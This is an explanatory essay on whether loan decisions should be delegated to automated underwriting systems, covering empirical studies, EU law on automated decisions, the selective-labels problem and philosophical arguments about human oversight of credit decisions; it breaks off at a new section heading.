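# Should Loan Decisions Be Delegated to Automated Systems? Responsibility and Human Oversight

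## How a loan is decided, and what it means to delegate the decision

Automated lending is the use of software to assess people who apply for credit and, often, to approve or refuse them. The software may follow rules that the lender's managers chose, or it may be a machine-learning model, which works out its own formula from records of past loans. Much of it relies on credit scores, which rank people by how likely they are to repay. Credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and payments, use them to calculate these scores, and sell the scores to lenders. The lender adds its own information about the applicant and refuses the application if the predicted risk is above a set cut-off.

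Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy home loans from American lenders, have run automated underwriting systems (software that assesses the risk of a loan) for more than thirty years, WTOP, a Washington news station, reported in 2026. Speed and cost explain much of the appeal of automated underwriting. A human underwriter can take up to 45 days to approve a mortgage, while the online lender Better says its system takes a median of two minutes and 24 seconds. Issuing a mortgage cost an American lender about $11,600 in 2023, and roughly two-thirds of that was labour.

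People disagree about whether lenders should delegate loan decisions to software. Part of the disagreement is about how often software and people misjudge applicants, and whom the mistakes hurt. The rest is about what a lender owes an applicant it refuses, such as reasons or a person who will answer for the outcome. Both issues depend on which part of the decision the software takes over, and applicants don't see every part.

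### From the form to the answer

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, reconstructed how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 people. Ten worked for lenders, and the other nine included debt counsellors, representatives of SCHUFA, the credit bureau German banks usually consult, and officials of BaFin, the financial supervisor. Banks publish little about their procedures, and the researchers concede that interviews describe them only in part. Their account shows well how the steps fit together but is weak evidence of how common each practice is.

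An applicant starts by filling in a form, either online or with an adviser at a branch. The system can consider only the information the form asks for. One banker complained that online applications have no space for free text, so the bank never gets a full account of an unusual situation. Interviewees also often named applicants' data-entry mistakes as a reason applications fail. An adviser at the front desk can catch some of these mistakes.

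The bank then combines its own data with data from a credit bureau. It uses its records of the applicant's income, spending and account history to produce an internal rating. The credit bureau supplies an external score that reflects factors such as missed payments and the number of credit cards and current loans. Some of the bureau's information comes from other businesses, such as mobile phone providers. The bank's system uses all this to calculate the applicant's creditworthiness and issue a recommendation. According to the interviewees, the system does not use machine learning, and instead follows rules that managers set and IT staff program. Employees who used it every day still tended to call it AI.

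The system shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has reached no clear result, so the loan officer passes the file to a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary from the institute where most of the team works, adds that front-desk staff have no authority to decide when the data are clear, except in unusual cases that call for an individual solution. Refused applicants often have little idea why they were turned down, since few consumers know which criteria banks apply or which ones mattered in their own case.

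One of the advisers described an application for which no rating system had a category. A man close to retirement had accepted a severance offer. His pension would start in ten months, and the severance pay was enough to support him and his partner until then. The couple could afford the loan, but the software treated the man as having no current income because he had left his job. The adviser said the system would always recommend refusal unless someone found another way to enter the facts, though an employee could overrule it.

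Another interviewee recalled parents on parental leave who wanted a home loan. A colleague found their situation understandable and told the interviewee to process everything by hand, and the loan went through. Züger and colleagues propose calling this a "special case handling role", in which an employee recognises that the system cannot represent a case and, with the bank's permission, removes it from the automated process.

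### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

A lender can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval is a loan to an applicant who then defaults, and a wrong refusal is the rejection of an applicant who would have repaid. "Wrong" here describes the outcome, or what it would have been, and does not imply that anyone acted badly. Even a lender with excellent predictions makes both errors, and usually makes more wrong refusals than one might expect.

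An invented example shows why. Suppose a loan earns the lender €600 if the borrower repays and costs it €6,000 if the borrower defaults. Let *p* be the probability of default. Lending pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

(1 − *p*) × 600 > *p* × 6,000

This holds when *p* is below 600/6,600, or about 9 per cent. A lender that wants to maximise profit therefore sets its cut-off near 9 per cent and refuses an applicant just above it who has a 90 per cent chance of repaying.

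If 1,000 people apply, 800 might fall below the cut-off, with an average risk of 3 per cent, and 200 above it, with an average risk of 20 per cent. The lender accepts the 800, and about 24 of them default. It refuses the 200, of whom about 40 would have defaulted and 160 would have repaid. The lender has made about 24 wrong approvals and 160 wrong refusals, even though its predictions were right on average in both groups. The proportions would change with other numbers, but whenever a default costs more than a repaid loan earns, the break-even risk is below 50 per cent, and a profit-seeking lender will refuse some people who would probably have repaid.

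The lender finds out about the 24 defaults when the payments stop, but the 160 wrong refusals leave no repayment record because the loans were never made. It can identify some of them from credit bureau records, which may show that a person it refused obtained a similar loan elsewhere and repaid it. It can also lend to a sample of applicants it would otherwise refuse and see whether they repay, though this will lead to more defaults. Without such steps, it can judge its refusals only by extrapolating from the people it accepted.

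The same limit affects the usual measures of success. Schwartz and Threadgill (2024), in *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending*, describe two types of measure that Fannie Mae uses to test Desktop Underwriter, its automated underwriting system. One is how well the software rates loans that go bad as riskier than loans that perform, and the other is how well it predicts the number that go bad. The late 2024 version improved on its predecessor by 14 per cent on the main ranking measure and about 4.5-fold on the main measure of accuracy. Both measures require loans with a payment history, so they exclude applicants who never got a mortgage.

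Staff face a similar imbalance. Züger and colleagues note that an employee whose bonus or promotion depends on accurate forecasts may become more cautious than one whose bank rewards lending volume. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a customer because the bank had once suffered a default in the customer's line of business. People remember defaults more readily than sound borrowers who went elsewhere. If the bank refused the man with the severance pay and he kept up his payments to another lender, the refusing bank's own figures would never show the mistake.

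### What a lender delegates

To delegate a decision is to let someone or something else make it on one's behalf. A loan decision has four parts, which different people may handle. Someone sets the goal, which for a bank includes at least profit, few defaults and compliance with the law. Someone sets the cut-off for approval, a person or system judges the individual case, and someone may have the power to reverse the result. A lender delegates the decision on an applicant to a system to the extent that the system's output settles the case and no person who has judged the case can change the result before it takes effect. Complete delegation produces an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. A successful complaint may later correct the outcome, but it doesn't change who made the original decision.

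People usually still set the goals and cut-offs, but they may not work for the lender. American mortgages are a clear example. Lenders use software called Desktop Underwriter to find out whether Fannie Mae is likely to buy a loan. A lender may still make a loan that Fannie Mae will not buy, but it must then keep the risk or find another buyer. Schwartz and Threadgill, who wrote for Fannie Mae, explain that no single factor determines the result, because the software weighs the borrower's finances and credit history together with the loan terms and the property. Several high-risk factors without enough to offset them can keep the applicant from getting the most favourable recommendation, "Approve/Eligible".

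Fannie Mae changes the level of risk it accepts. Until November 2025, a borrower needed a minimum credit score from an outside company before the assessment could begin. Fannie Mae then replaced this requirement with its own risk threshold. It expected the switch to have a negligible effect on approvals, according to its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2026) announced a further change to the minimum credit risk standards, for all files that lenders create on or after 27 June 2026. Fannie Mae expected this change to cause a "moderate reduction" in Approve/Eligible recommendations, and cited market conditions and data on loan performance as its reasons.

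Two households with identical finances could therefore receive different answers because one lender opened its file a day later than the other. Staff at Fannie Mae chose the standard, not the loan officers or the software. They had done the same in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and again in 2022 and 2023, when they expected the housing market to weaken. Since 2025 the company has been able to adjust the assessment up to four times a year, whereas it previously averaged one or two changes. Even a lender that keeps a human underwriter for every file does not set the cut-off itself.

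Who judges the case is harder to establish, as four arrangements show. In the first, a hypothetical bank refuses everyone whose bureau score falls below a fixed number and lends to everyone else. People at the bank chose the goal and the cut-off, but the bureau's formula judges every applicant, and no employee can change the result before the applicant hears it. The bank has delegated the decision completely, to a separate company whose formula it may never have seen. The man with the severance pay might do well here. Züger and colleagues list payment defaults, credit cards and current loans as ingredients of the external score, so someone who has always paid on time could pass whether or not he draws a salary. Whether complete delegation hurts an unusual applicant therefore depends on which data the formula uses.

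Suppose a loan officer must sign each of the system's recommendations and has signed all of them. Whether the officer judged the cases depends on what would have happened if something had been wrong with one. An officer who checks each file and happens to agree has judged every case. One who signs files unread, or has no authority to refuse, has judged none, and the bank has delegated as much as it would have without the signature. Both officers leave identical records. A low number of overrides, meaning departures by a person from what the system recommends or decides, doesn't distinguish them either, since a good system gives a careful officer few reasons to depart from it. To tell them apart, one needs to know what each officer saw and was free to do.

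The German traffic light comes close to another arrangement, in which the system decides all but the doubtful cases, since green and red files are largely delegated and only yellow files are not. One credit risk expert told Züger and colleagues that "people make the decisions" and described analysts who approve loans despite a poor rating and refuse them despite a good one. That description fits the yellow files well but the green and red ones less well, given that front-desk staff may not decide clear cases. The lender can also change how much it delegates by widening or narrowing the yellow band, without changing any rule about income or debt.

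But the system also decides which cases are doubtful, and it does not class the man in the severance case as one. His income field is empty, and the rules treat an applicant without income as a clear refusal. He gets a red light, and the analyst who could have understood his situation never sees the file. Referral protects only applicants whose cases the system classes as doubtful. An applicant it wrongly classes as a clear refusal depends on an adviser who notices the problem and takes the file off the automated path, and someone who fills in the form alone at home has no adviser. Züger and colleagues warn that further automation could leave applicants as the only people who handle their own data, with the outcome depending on how well they do it.

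A language model, the technology behind chatbots, can draft a credit memo for a person to approve. The memo sets out an applicant's finances and argues for or against the loan. Univest, a bank in the eastern United States, does something similar on a smaller scale. Its head of mortgage banking told WTOP that the bank uses AI to help make sense of complex tax returns and that "a human is making the decision". He is right by the four questions, because people at the bank set the goal and the standard, judge the case and can reject it. But they delegate the choice of facts on which they judge. If a model left the severance payment out of its memo, or mentioned it without the date on which the pension starts, the officer would decide conscientiously but with a false picture of the applicant. On the other hand, a model that reads letters and bank statements could pick up an explanation for which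 the German form has no field. How much the bank has delegated depends on whether the officer goes back to the documents, and a signed memo is no better evidence of that than a signed score.

### When the score is the decision

European Union law makes a similar distinction in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts automated decisions. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, identifies three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, as refusing credit does. When all three hold, the decision is banned unless a contract requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. Decisions allowed under these exceptions must have safeguards.

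A lender might try to avoid the second condition simply by putting an employee at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem on 7 December 2023. According to *SCHUFA case*, a note by the law firm TLT, a German bank refused a woman a loan on the basis of a score from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to erase data about her. Her dispute reached the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred it to the CJEU. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) names her only as OQ and lists the German state of Hesse as her opponent, with SCHUFA as an intervening party.

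The judges had to settle whether a credit score is itself a decision, since SCHUFA had only calculated a probability and the bank had turned the woman down. Nobody disputed that refusing credit is the kind of decision Article 22 covers, or that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks used the scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes them as saying that an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to refusal. They concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

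The ruling closes a gap in responsibility between the credit bureau and the bank. Without it, SCHUFA could have argued that it refuses nobody, and the bank that it runs no automated scoring of its own. The data protection lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit bureau and not just on the lender. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also held the article to be a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The judges did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to the law firm Michalsons, they sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption permits such scoring.

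Among the four arrangements, the judgment plainly covers the score that a bank always follows. Its reach beyond that is less certain, because the court did not quantify "draws strongly" and was ruling on a description of almost automatic refusal. In the process that Züger and colleagues reconstructed, the recommendation depends heavily on the bureau's score but also uses the bank's own data, so whether the judgment applies to a given bank would depend on how often a poor score alone produces a red light. In the severance case, the score may have played no part, since the bank's own income rule blocked the loan. The question would then be whether a bank employee had judged the application.

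Züger and colleagues read the judgment broadly, counting a process as automated even inside a single bank if a person accepts a recommendation without further consideration. That fits the court's reasoning, because the test depends on what people do with the output, not on who formally makes the decision. But the court ruled on a probability value that one company passes to another. A language model's memo is not a number and usually does not come from an outside bureau, so the judgment does not settle whether an officer who relies on such a memo has let the model decide.

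### How far lending is automated

Few figures exist on the share of loans that lenders decide without a person, and surveys of AI in finance are an imperfect substitute. The best known surveys come from the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. In the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported on their uses of AI. Of those uses, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous.

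The two authorities published a newer survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the survey's 196 respondents use AI, up from 75 per cent two years before, but that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed in between. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps with some independence. Most of these agents support decisions that people make and execute, and 2 per cent of the firms had given agents broad autonomy. The matching 2 per cent from 2024 was a share of uses, not firms, so the two figures do not show that nothing has changed.

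Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of respondents expected AI agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even with planned deployments included. British firms have adopted AI quickly but are holding back from letting agents make the kind of decision a loan applicant faces.

Both surveys cover the whole financial sector, from insurers to payment firms, and ask about AI, so they don't show that people decide most loans. A bank can refuse an applicant automatically using a few fixed rules that it would not report as AI. HIIG describes such if-then systems as the prevailing method in German credit assessment and says adaptive AI is not yet widespread there.

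Automation has gone further in the American mortgage market. According to Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report*, a "substantial majority" of the loans on single-family homes the company acquires pass through its Desktop Underwriter software. WTOP reported that Fannie Mae added machine-learning models to the software in January 2026. After the software makes a recommendation, lenders must still check documents and confirm what borrowers declare. But the same software now assesses the risk of most of the mortgages Fannie Mae buys, whichever lender the borrower went to.

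## The argument that the more accurate decider should decide

If Fannie Mae's software already assesses most of the mortgages the company buys, a lender might ask why it should keep people in the decision at all. The main argument for full delegation has three premises:

1. A loan decision is mainly a prediction of whether the applicant will repay.
2. Models predict repayment better than loan officers do.
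3. Whoever predicts better should decide.

If all three claims are true, a bank that keeps its officers in charge makes worse decisions, which harm both the bank and its applicants. Evidence from lending can show whether models predict better than officers, but not whether the better predictor should have the final say.

### Lending as prediction

Economists who study credit often take the first premise for granted. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Chinese small-business lender, calls the loan decision "fundamentally a prediction problem". The philosopher James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) offers a reason to treat loan decisions this way. It separates decisions under clear standards, which we can sort into correct and incorrect, from decisions under fuzzy standards, which we often cannot. Betting on a horse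 has a clear standard, and a bettor who keeps picking winners need not explain how. Choosing a career has a fuzzy one, so the reasons behind the choice matter more.

Lending resembles the horse race in that a borrower either repays or defaults, and the lender can keep a record of the outcomes. Moor holds that a computer's competence at a task is an empirical matter and that a good enough record is sufficient evidence of it, whether or not the computer reaches its answers as a person would.

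An invented example illustrates the value of more accurate loan decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply for similar loans, of whom 9,000 would repay and 1,000 would default. A repaid loan earns the lender €800 and a default costs it €5,000. Loan officers approve 8,100 of the applicants who would repay and 500 of those who would default, while a model approves 8,370 and 400.

| | Loan officers | Model | Approving everyone |
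|---|---|---|---|
| Sound applicants approved | 8,100 | 8,370 | 9,000 |
| Wrong approvals | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 900 | 630 | 0 |
| Profit | €3.98m | €4.70m | €2.20m |
| Decisions that turn out right | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.0% |

The officers' decisions earn the bank €800 on each of 8,100 sound loans and lose €5,000 on each of 500 defaults, which leaves €3.98 million. The same calculation for the model gives €4.70 million. Of the extra €716,000, €500,000 comes from 100 fewer defaults and €216,000 from 270 more sound loans. The model also wrongly refuses 270 fewer people, so on these figures the interests of the lender and its applicants align.

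The last column shows that accuracy can be a misleading measure. A lender that approves everyone is right more often than either the officers or the model, but earns less than both. The share of right decisions counts a wrong refusal and a wrong approval equally, although one default cancels the lender's profit on more than six good loans. Judging which decider is better therefore requires first deciding how much each kind of error matters.

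A lender that earns €800 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default breaks even at a default risk of 800/5,800, or about 13.8 per cent. If it accepted 100 applicants who each had a 14 per cent risk, 86 would repay and 14 would default, so it would earn €68,800 and lose €70,000. It therefore refuses 86 people who would have repaid in order to avoid a net loss of €1,200, or €12 per applicant. The model has predicted correctly, because 14 per cent of this group really would default. Better predictions can move some people out of the group, but a profit-seeking lender will refuse everyone who remains in it.

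Prediction is thus a large part of the loan decision, but the lender must also decide how much to offer and at what price. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, studied a large car-finance company that adopted automated credit scoring, and estimated that the scoring raised profit by about $1,000 a loan. Roughly half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers, and the rest came from offering more generous loans to low-risk borrowers.

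### A randomised test in car lending

Comparing a bank that automates with one that doesn't is a poor test of whether software predicts better than people, because the two banks attract different borrowers. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, avoided this problem by using data from an experiment. In 2013 a large American car-finance company introduced software that could replace its human underwriters entirely, and ran it alongside them. The company sent each application to the software or to a human underwriter at random, with equal probability. The experiment covered about two million applications from 4,000 dealerships and produced about 140,000 loans, according to their 2021 conference slides of the same title.

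In relative terms, the software's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable than the underwriters' and had a 6.8 per cent lower default rate. In absolute terms, according to the slides, the profit margin was 26.4 per cent on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher on the software's. The software's default rate was 1.6 points lower, which implies roughly 21.9 per cent against 23.5 per cent for the underwriters. These borrowers were a risky group, and more than a fifth of them defaulted whether the software or an underwriter had assessed them.

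The underwriters and the software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters' results fell sharply, while the software's stayed fairly stable. Many people would expect the reverse because they think experience counts most in difficult cases. But the researchers measured complexity by how inaccurate a statistical forecast of default was likely to be. An applicant can be hard to forecast without having an unusual story, and we cannot tell from the experiment how the software would have treated the man with the severance pay in the German interviews.

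Poor prediction was only one reason the underwriters did worse. The company bids against other lenders for loans that car dealers have arranged. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2020 draft by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, explains that the underwriters' monthly commission gave them a reason to bid low and win the deal. They charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points below the software's. The company also placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers who wanted more than 125 per cent of the car's value, and the underwriters' loans clustered at that limit. Just below it, the software's loans were 8 percentage points less likely than the underwriters' to default within three years.

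An underwriter who expects a loan to default may still approve it to earn a commission. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the company did better with its software than with staff paid as they were, but weaker evidence that people are worse at predicting default. Chen and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Liu that does support the claim about prediction. In it, a machine-learning model outperformed a small-business lender's officers, partly because the officers used less of the recorded data and gave too much weight to the most striking parts. A defender of delegation can add that any underwriter a lender hires will have interests of their own, whereas software earns no commission. That is a good reason for a lender to prefer software, but it concerns incentives, not accuracy.

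The experiment also does not establish how much applicants gained. Those whose files went to the software paid more for their loans, so part of the extra profit came from them. The researchers had no data on rejected applications. Because the software and the underwriters produced about the same number of loans, they infer in their draft that the software won or accepted business about as often as the staff did, but this does not show how many creditworthy applicants either refused.

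### When conditions change

The experiment covered loans up to 2019, a fairly calm period. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, examined what happened to American car loans after the COVID-19 pandemic began. No lender had assigned applications at random, so she used the fact that, at the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance that software would handle an application jumped at certain credit scores, such as 720 at Nissan. A borrower who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719, so if loans just above the threshold perform differently from those just below, the most likely cause is how the lender assessed them.

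Khoei found no significant difference in defaults for loans made before the pandemic. That fits the car-loan experiment, because the thresholds lie at fairly high credit scores, where software had shown little advantage. Among loans made after the pandemic began, she estimates that automated ones were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within 12 months, 9.1 points within 24 and 14.3 points within 36.

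The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Only 2.7 per cent of loans in that sample defaulted within 36 months, so a gap of 14 points cannot hold for borrowers in general. It applies to the minority whom the threshold moved from a human underwriter to the software, and it comes from scaling up a much smaller difference in defaults. Khoei's other comparison gives a more plausible size, with 36-month default rates rising 2.6 points more at lenders that automated everything than at lenders that used both software and human underwriters, although these lenders may have differed in other ways.

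Khoei attributes the extra defaults at fully automated lenders to government relief, which had temporarily raised people's credit scores. Models trained on older data could not allow for this, but human underwriters did, by making smaller loans over shorter periods. The extra defaults were concentrated among borrowers with low incomes and low credit scores. The gap narrowed over the following years, probably because lenders had updated their models with new data.

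A model that is more accurate in normal times may therefore not be more accurate in a crisis. Moor allowed for this when he wrote of finding out which decisions computers can make competently "at those times". A lender also can't simply return to human underwriters when its model starts to fail. Khoei notes that fully automated lenders had no staff to pass cases to, and that even mixed lenders moved only about 2.6 percentage points of their loans to manual review.

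### Language models as underwriters

The software in these studies uses recorded figures such as income, debt and credit score. Language models can also read a letter or an explanation, but so far the evidence on how well they predict default comes mostly from benchmark tests, not live lending. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

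In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), three small language models scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on predicting loan repayment, against 0.73 for LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning method. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, found a similar gap on credit-card data. A language model given a few examples scored 0.72, and a random forest, another conventional method, scored 0.79. The language model reached 0.78, nearly matching the random forest, once the researchers added a conventional model's estimate of the default risk to its prompt. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a GPT model with a simple prompt did worse than machine-learning models on loans from the online platform LendingClub.

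These results come from small models, simple prompts and data in tables, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with an applicant's full file. Tables leave out most of what a language model can read and older software cannot. In *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested text directly by having ChatGPT analyse and refine loan officers' written assessments. In the 2024 version of the paper, they reported that the officers' texts improved predictions of default and that ChatGPT's versions improved them more.

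Reading text also exposes a model to errors that it would avoid if it used only tabular data. In a test reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model received two versions of a request for $73,937 to pay for a holiday. It rejected the casually worded version, calling the holiday a "significant red flag", but approved the formally worded one, rating the risk very low. Wording might carry some information about repayment, but hardly enough to turn a very low risk into a refusal. Such reversals are not the norm. For one model, approval rates for fluent and error-filled English differed by about 3.5 percentage points on average.

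AEA RCT Registry's *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* describes a bank trial that was due to run from September 2025 to September 2026, in which loan officers whose staff numbers end in an odd digit receive an AI assistant. The researchers planned to record the officer's assessment, the assistant's assessment and the final action, and to track approvals and loan performance. Because the officers still decide, the trial tests AI as an adviser, not as the sole underwriter.

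### The missing outcomes

A lender can observe whether applicants repay or default only if it accepted them. These outcomes are the "labels" a model should learn to predict, and researchers call their absence for refused applicants the selective-labels problem. It affects both training a model and comparing it with people.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains precisely what goes wrong in training. The lender wants to know P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the probability that an applicant with recorded characteristics *X* will default. But it can only use its records to estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *D* = 1), where *D* = 1 means someone approved the loan. The two are equal if the officers' approvals depended on nothing relevant to repayment apart from *X*.

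Approvals often depend on information that the bank does not record. Suppose officers refuse most applicants who have no salary but approve the few who bring proof of large savings, and nearly all of those few repay. If the bank does not record savings, a model trained on its records will rate applicants without a salary as safe, and it will approve the people whom the officers had good reason to refuse.

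The comparison in the 10,000-applicant example has the same weakness. A real lender would know that its officers had approved 8,600 people and that 500 of them had defaulted, but it could not know that 900 of the others would have repaid. Suppose the model would approve the same 8,100 sound borrowers, reject 100 of the 500 who defaulted, and add 270 people whom the officers had refused. Past records confirm the saving on the 100 defaults but do not show whether the 270 would have repaid. If all of them repaid, the model would earn €4.70 million, as in the table. If none did, it would earn €3.13 million, less than the officers' €3.98 million. The model earns more than the officers only if more than about 54 per cent of the 270 would repay.

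A lender can have no repayment outcome for most of its applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses data from CommBank, an Australian bank, where 44.9 per cent of applications led to a loan and 2 per cent of those loans defaulted within five months. The other applications had no repayment outcome, either because the bank refused them or because the applicant turned down the offer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers who test lending algorithms on approved applicants therefore get a systematically distorted picture of the algorithms' accuracy among all applicants.

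Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about the officers. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that researchers can recover the true comparison if the data include everything that influenced the officers' decisions and is also related to repayment, and if every type of applicant had some chance of approval. When the officers saw more than the data contain, researchers can at best estimate a range of possible answers. The 2018 paper on expert consistency gives a reason to doubt the condition about approval, which is that experts who agree with each other will always refuse some types of applicant.

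If the lender fills the gap by granting a sample of loans it would normally refuse, the cost depends on how far above the cut-off it goes. In the example, lending to 100 people with a 14 per cent risk costs only €1,200, while lending to 100 people with a 30 per cent risk costs €94,000. Lenders can therefore learn a good deal about borderline applicants cheaply, but not about those far above the cut-off. This means that an applicant whom the system wrongly places far above the cut-off is the least likely to benefit.

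The car-loan experiment avoided much of this problem by randomly assigning who assessed each application. The researchers could therefore compare two sets of real loans from similar pools of applicants, without having to estimate how the software's choices would have turned out. Chen and colleagues could not make such a comparison. In their sample of about 18,500 loans, the officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, against an estimated 13,377 yuan under the AI system's recommendations. But officers had approved every loan in the sample, and the system had recommended refusing 61 per cent of them. The researchers estimated the system's profit from the loan size and interest rate it had suggested, as if the loans had gone ahead. Their comparison is informative about loan terms, but it cannot show whether the officers or the system were better at choosing borrowers.

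### Who sets the cut-off

Predicting more accurately does not by itself give a model the right to decide. Moor separates the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people might be able to make a president's decisions well, but only the person who won the election has the power to make them. A good record shows that a model has the ability, but someone still needs a reason to give it the power.

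Moor thought competence was a strong reason for letting a person or computer decide, but he didn't treat it as a rule. He rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a few extra mistakes. The same reasoning counts against the maxim that the more competent party must always decide, since other considerations can outweigh competence whether the person or the computer is more competent. Moor also rejected the maxim that people must always be able to override a computer. He imagined computer-driven cars that are much safer than human drivers, but whose accident rate soars whenever people take over. He argued that there would then be a persuasive moral case for removing the override. A lender whose staff reliably made a model's decisions worse could appeal to the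 same argument.

He thought the only decisions computers should never make were those about basic goals and values, and the priorities among them. Any other decision should go to whichever decider proves to serve those goals best. In lending, this suggests that a model may estimate an applicant's risk at 14 per cent, while people decide whether that is too high.

The cut-off of 13.8 per cent is based only on the lender's gains and losses. Suppose the lender decided that each wrong refusal also does €500 of harm to the applicant. Lending to someone who repays would then be worth €1,300, and the break-even risk would rise to 1,300/6,300, or 20.6 per cent. If the lender also counted €2,000 for the harm that a default does to the borrower, the break-even risk would fall to 1,300/8,300, or 15.7 per cent. An applicant with a 15 per cent risk would be refused under the original cut-off but given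 the loan under either of the others, though the prediction is the same. More data on repayment would not show which cut-off is right, because that depends on whose losses count and for how much.

The Chinese lender that Chen and colleagues studied shows how such choices can outweigh accuracy. From 2021 to mid-2023, its AI system decided every application without human intervention. Then regulators capped interest rates, and the system could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. In the example, a cap that cut the profit on a repaid loan from €800 to €500 would lower the break-even risk from 13.8 to 9.1 per cent, and the lender would turn away applicants whose risk fell between those figures. The Chinese lender found that it was refusing so many applicants that it could not grow, so it hired new loan officers and gave them the final decision. It made the switch because of the new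 rules and its wish to grow, not because of who predicted better.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, described this as the difference between deciding and choosing. Deciding is calculation, which people can ultimately program a computer to do. Choosing requires judgement, in which a person weighs things that have no common measure and draws on their own values. Comparing an applicant's risk with a cut-off is deciding in this sense, while setting the cut-off or making an exception for the couple on parental leave in the German interviews is choosing.

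Weizenbaum wanted to keep computers out of far more kinds of decisions than Moor did. Moor quotes him as conceding that computers might reach "correct" decisions in court or in psychiatry, but only "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence, since a doctor from outside a community may treat its members better than anyone within it. Moor is more convincing where the task is to predict default, because a model can estimate who will fall behind without knowing what debt is like. But his reply does not address the distinction between deciding and choosing. A record of correct forecasts is evidence that a model forecasts well, but it gives the model no special authority on how much a wrong refusal should matter.

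The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) identifies a different weakness in Moor's division of labour in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*. She argues that people cannot keep values out of computers' hands, because values are already part of computer decision making. In lending, someone has to define default before a model can predict it. The CommBank data record defaults within five months, so a model trained on them would count a borrower who defaults after a year as a success. Someone also has to choose the data. NBER's *Underwriting Based on Cash Flow Helps Younger Entrepreneurs Access Credit* summarises research on about 1.1 million applications to three online small-business lenders. Personal credit scores rose steadily with the owner's age, and older owners were approved more often even though default rates after lending were similar. Younger owners gained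 when lenders added data on their businesses' cash flow. A lender that relies on the personal score alone therefore favours older owners before its model makes any predictions.

Johnson's objection shows that a lender cannot leave facts to the model and keep values for the board, but it does not show that models choose the values. People picked the definition of default, the data and the cut-off in all these cases, even if some of them never noticed that they were making a moral choice. Moor's restriction therefore still applies as a requirement on lenders, who should know which choices their system contains and be ready to defend or change them. Human judgement also contains hidden choices, as the car underwriters' commission showed, and a written cut-off is at least easier to question than an officer's habits.

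The original argument now supports only leaving predictions to whoever predicts better. To justify full delegation, a lender must also show that its cut-off gives proper weight to the people it refuses, and an average gain is not enough to show that. The 270 fewer wrong refusals in the example are a net figure. The model might approve 700 sound applicants whom the officers would have refused, and refuse 430 sound applicants whom the officers would have accepted. Those 430 people would lose a loan because the lender switched to the better predictor, and the net figure would be the same whether they were a random mix of applicants or mostly members of one group.

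## Discrimination by people and by models

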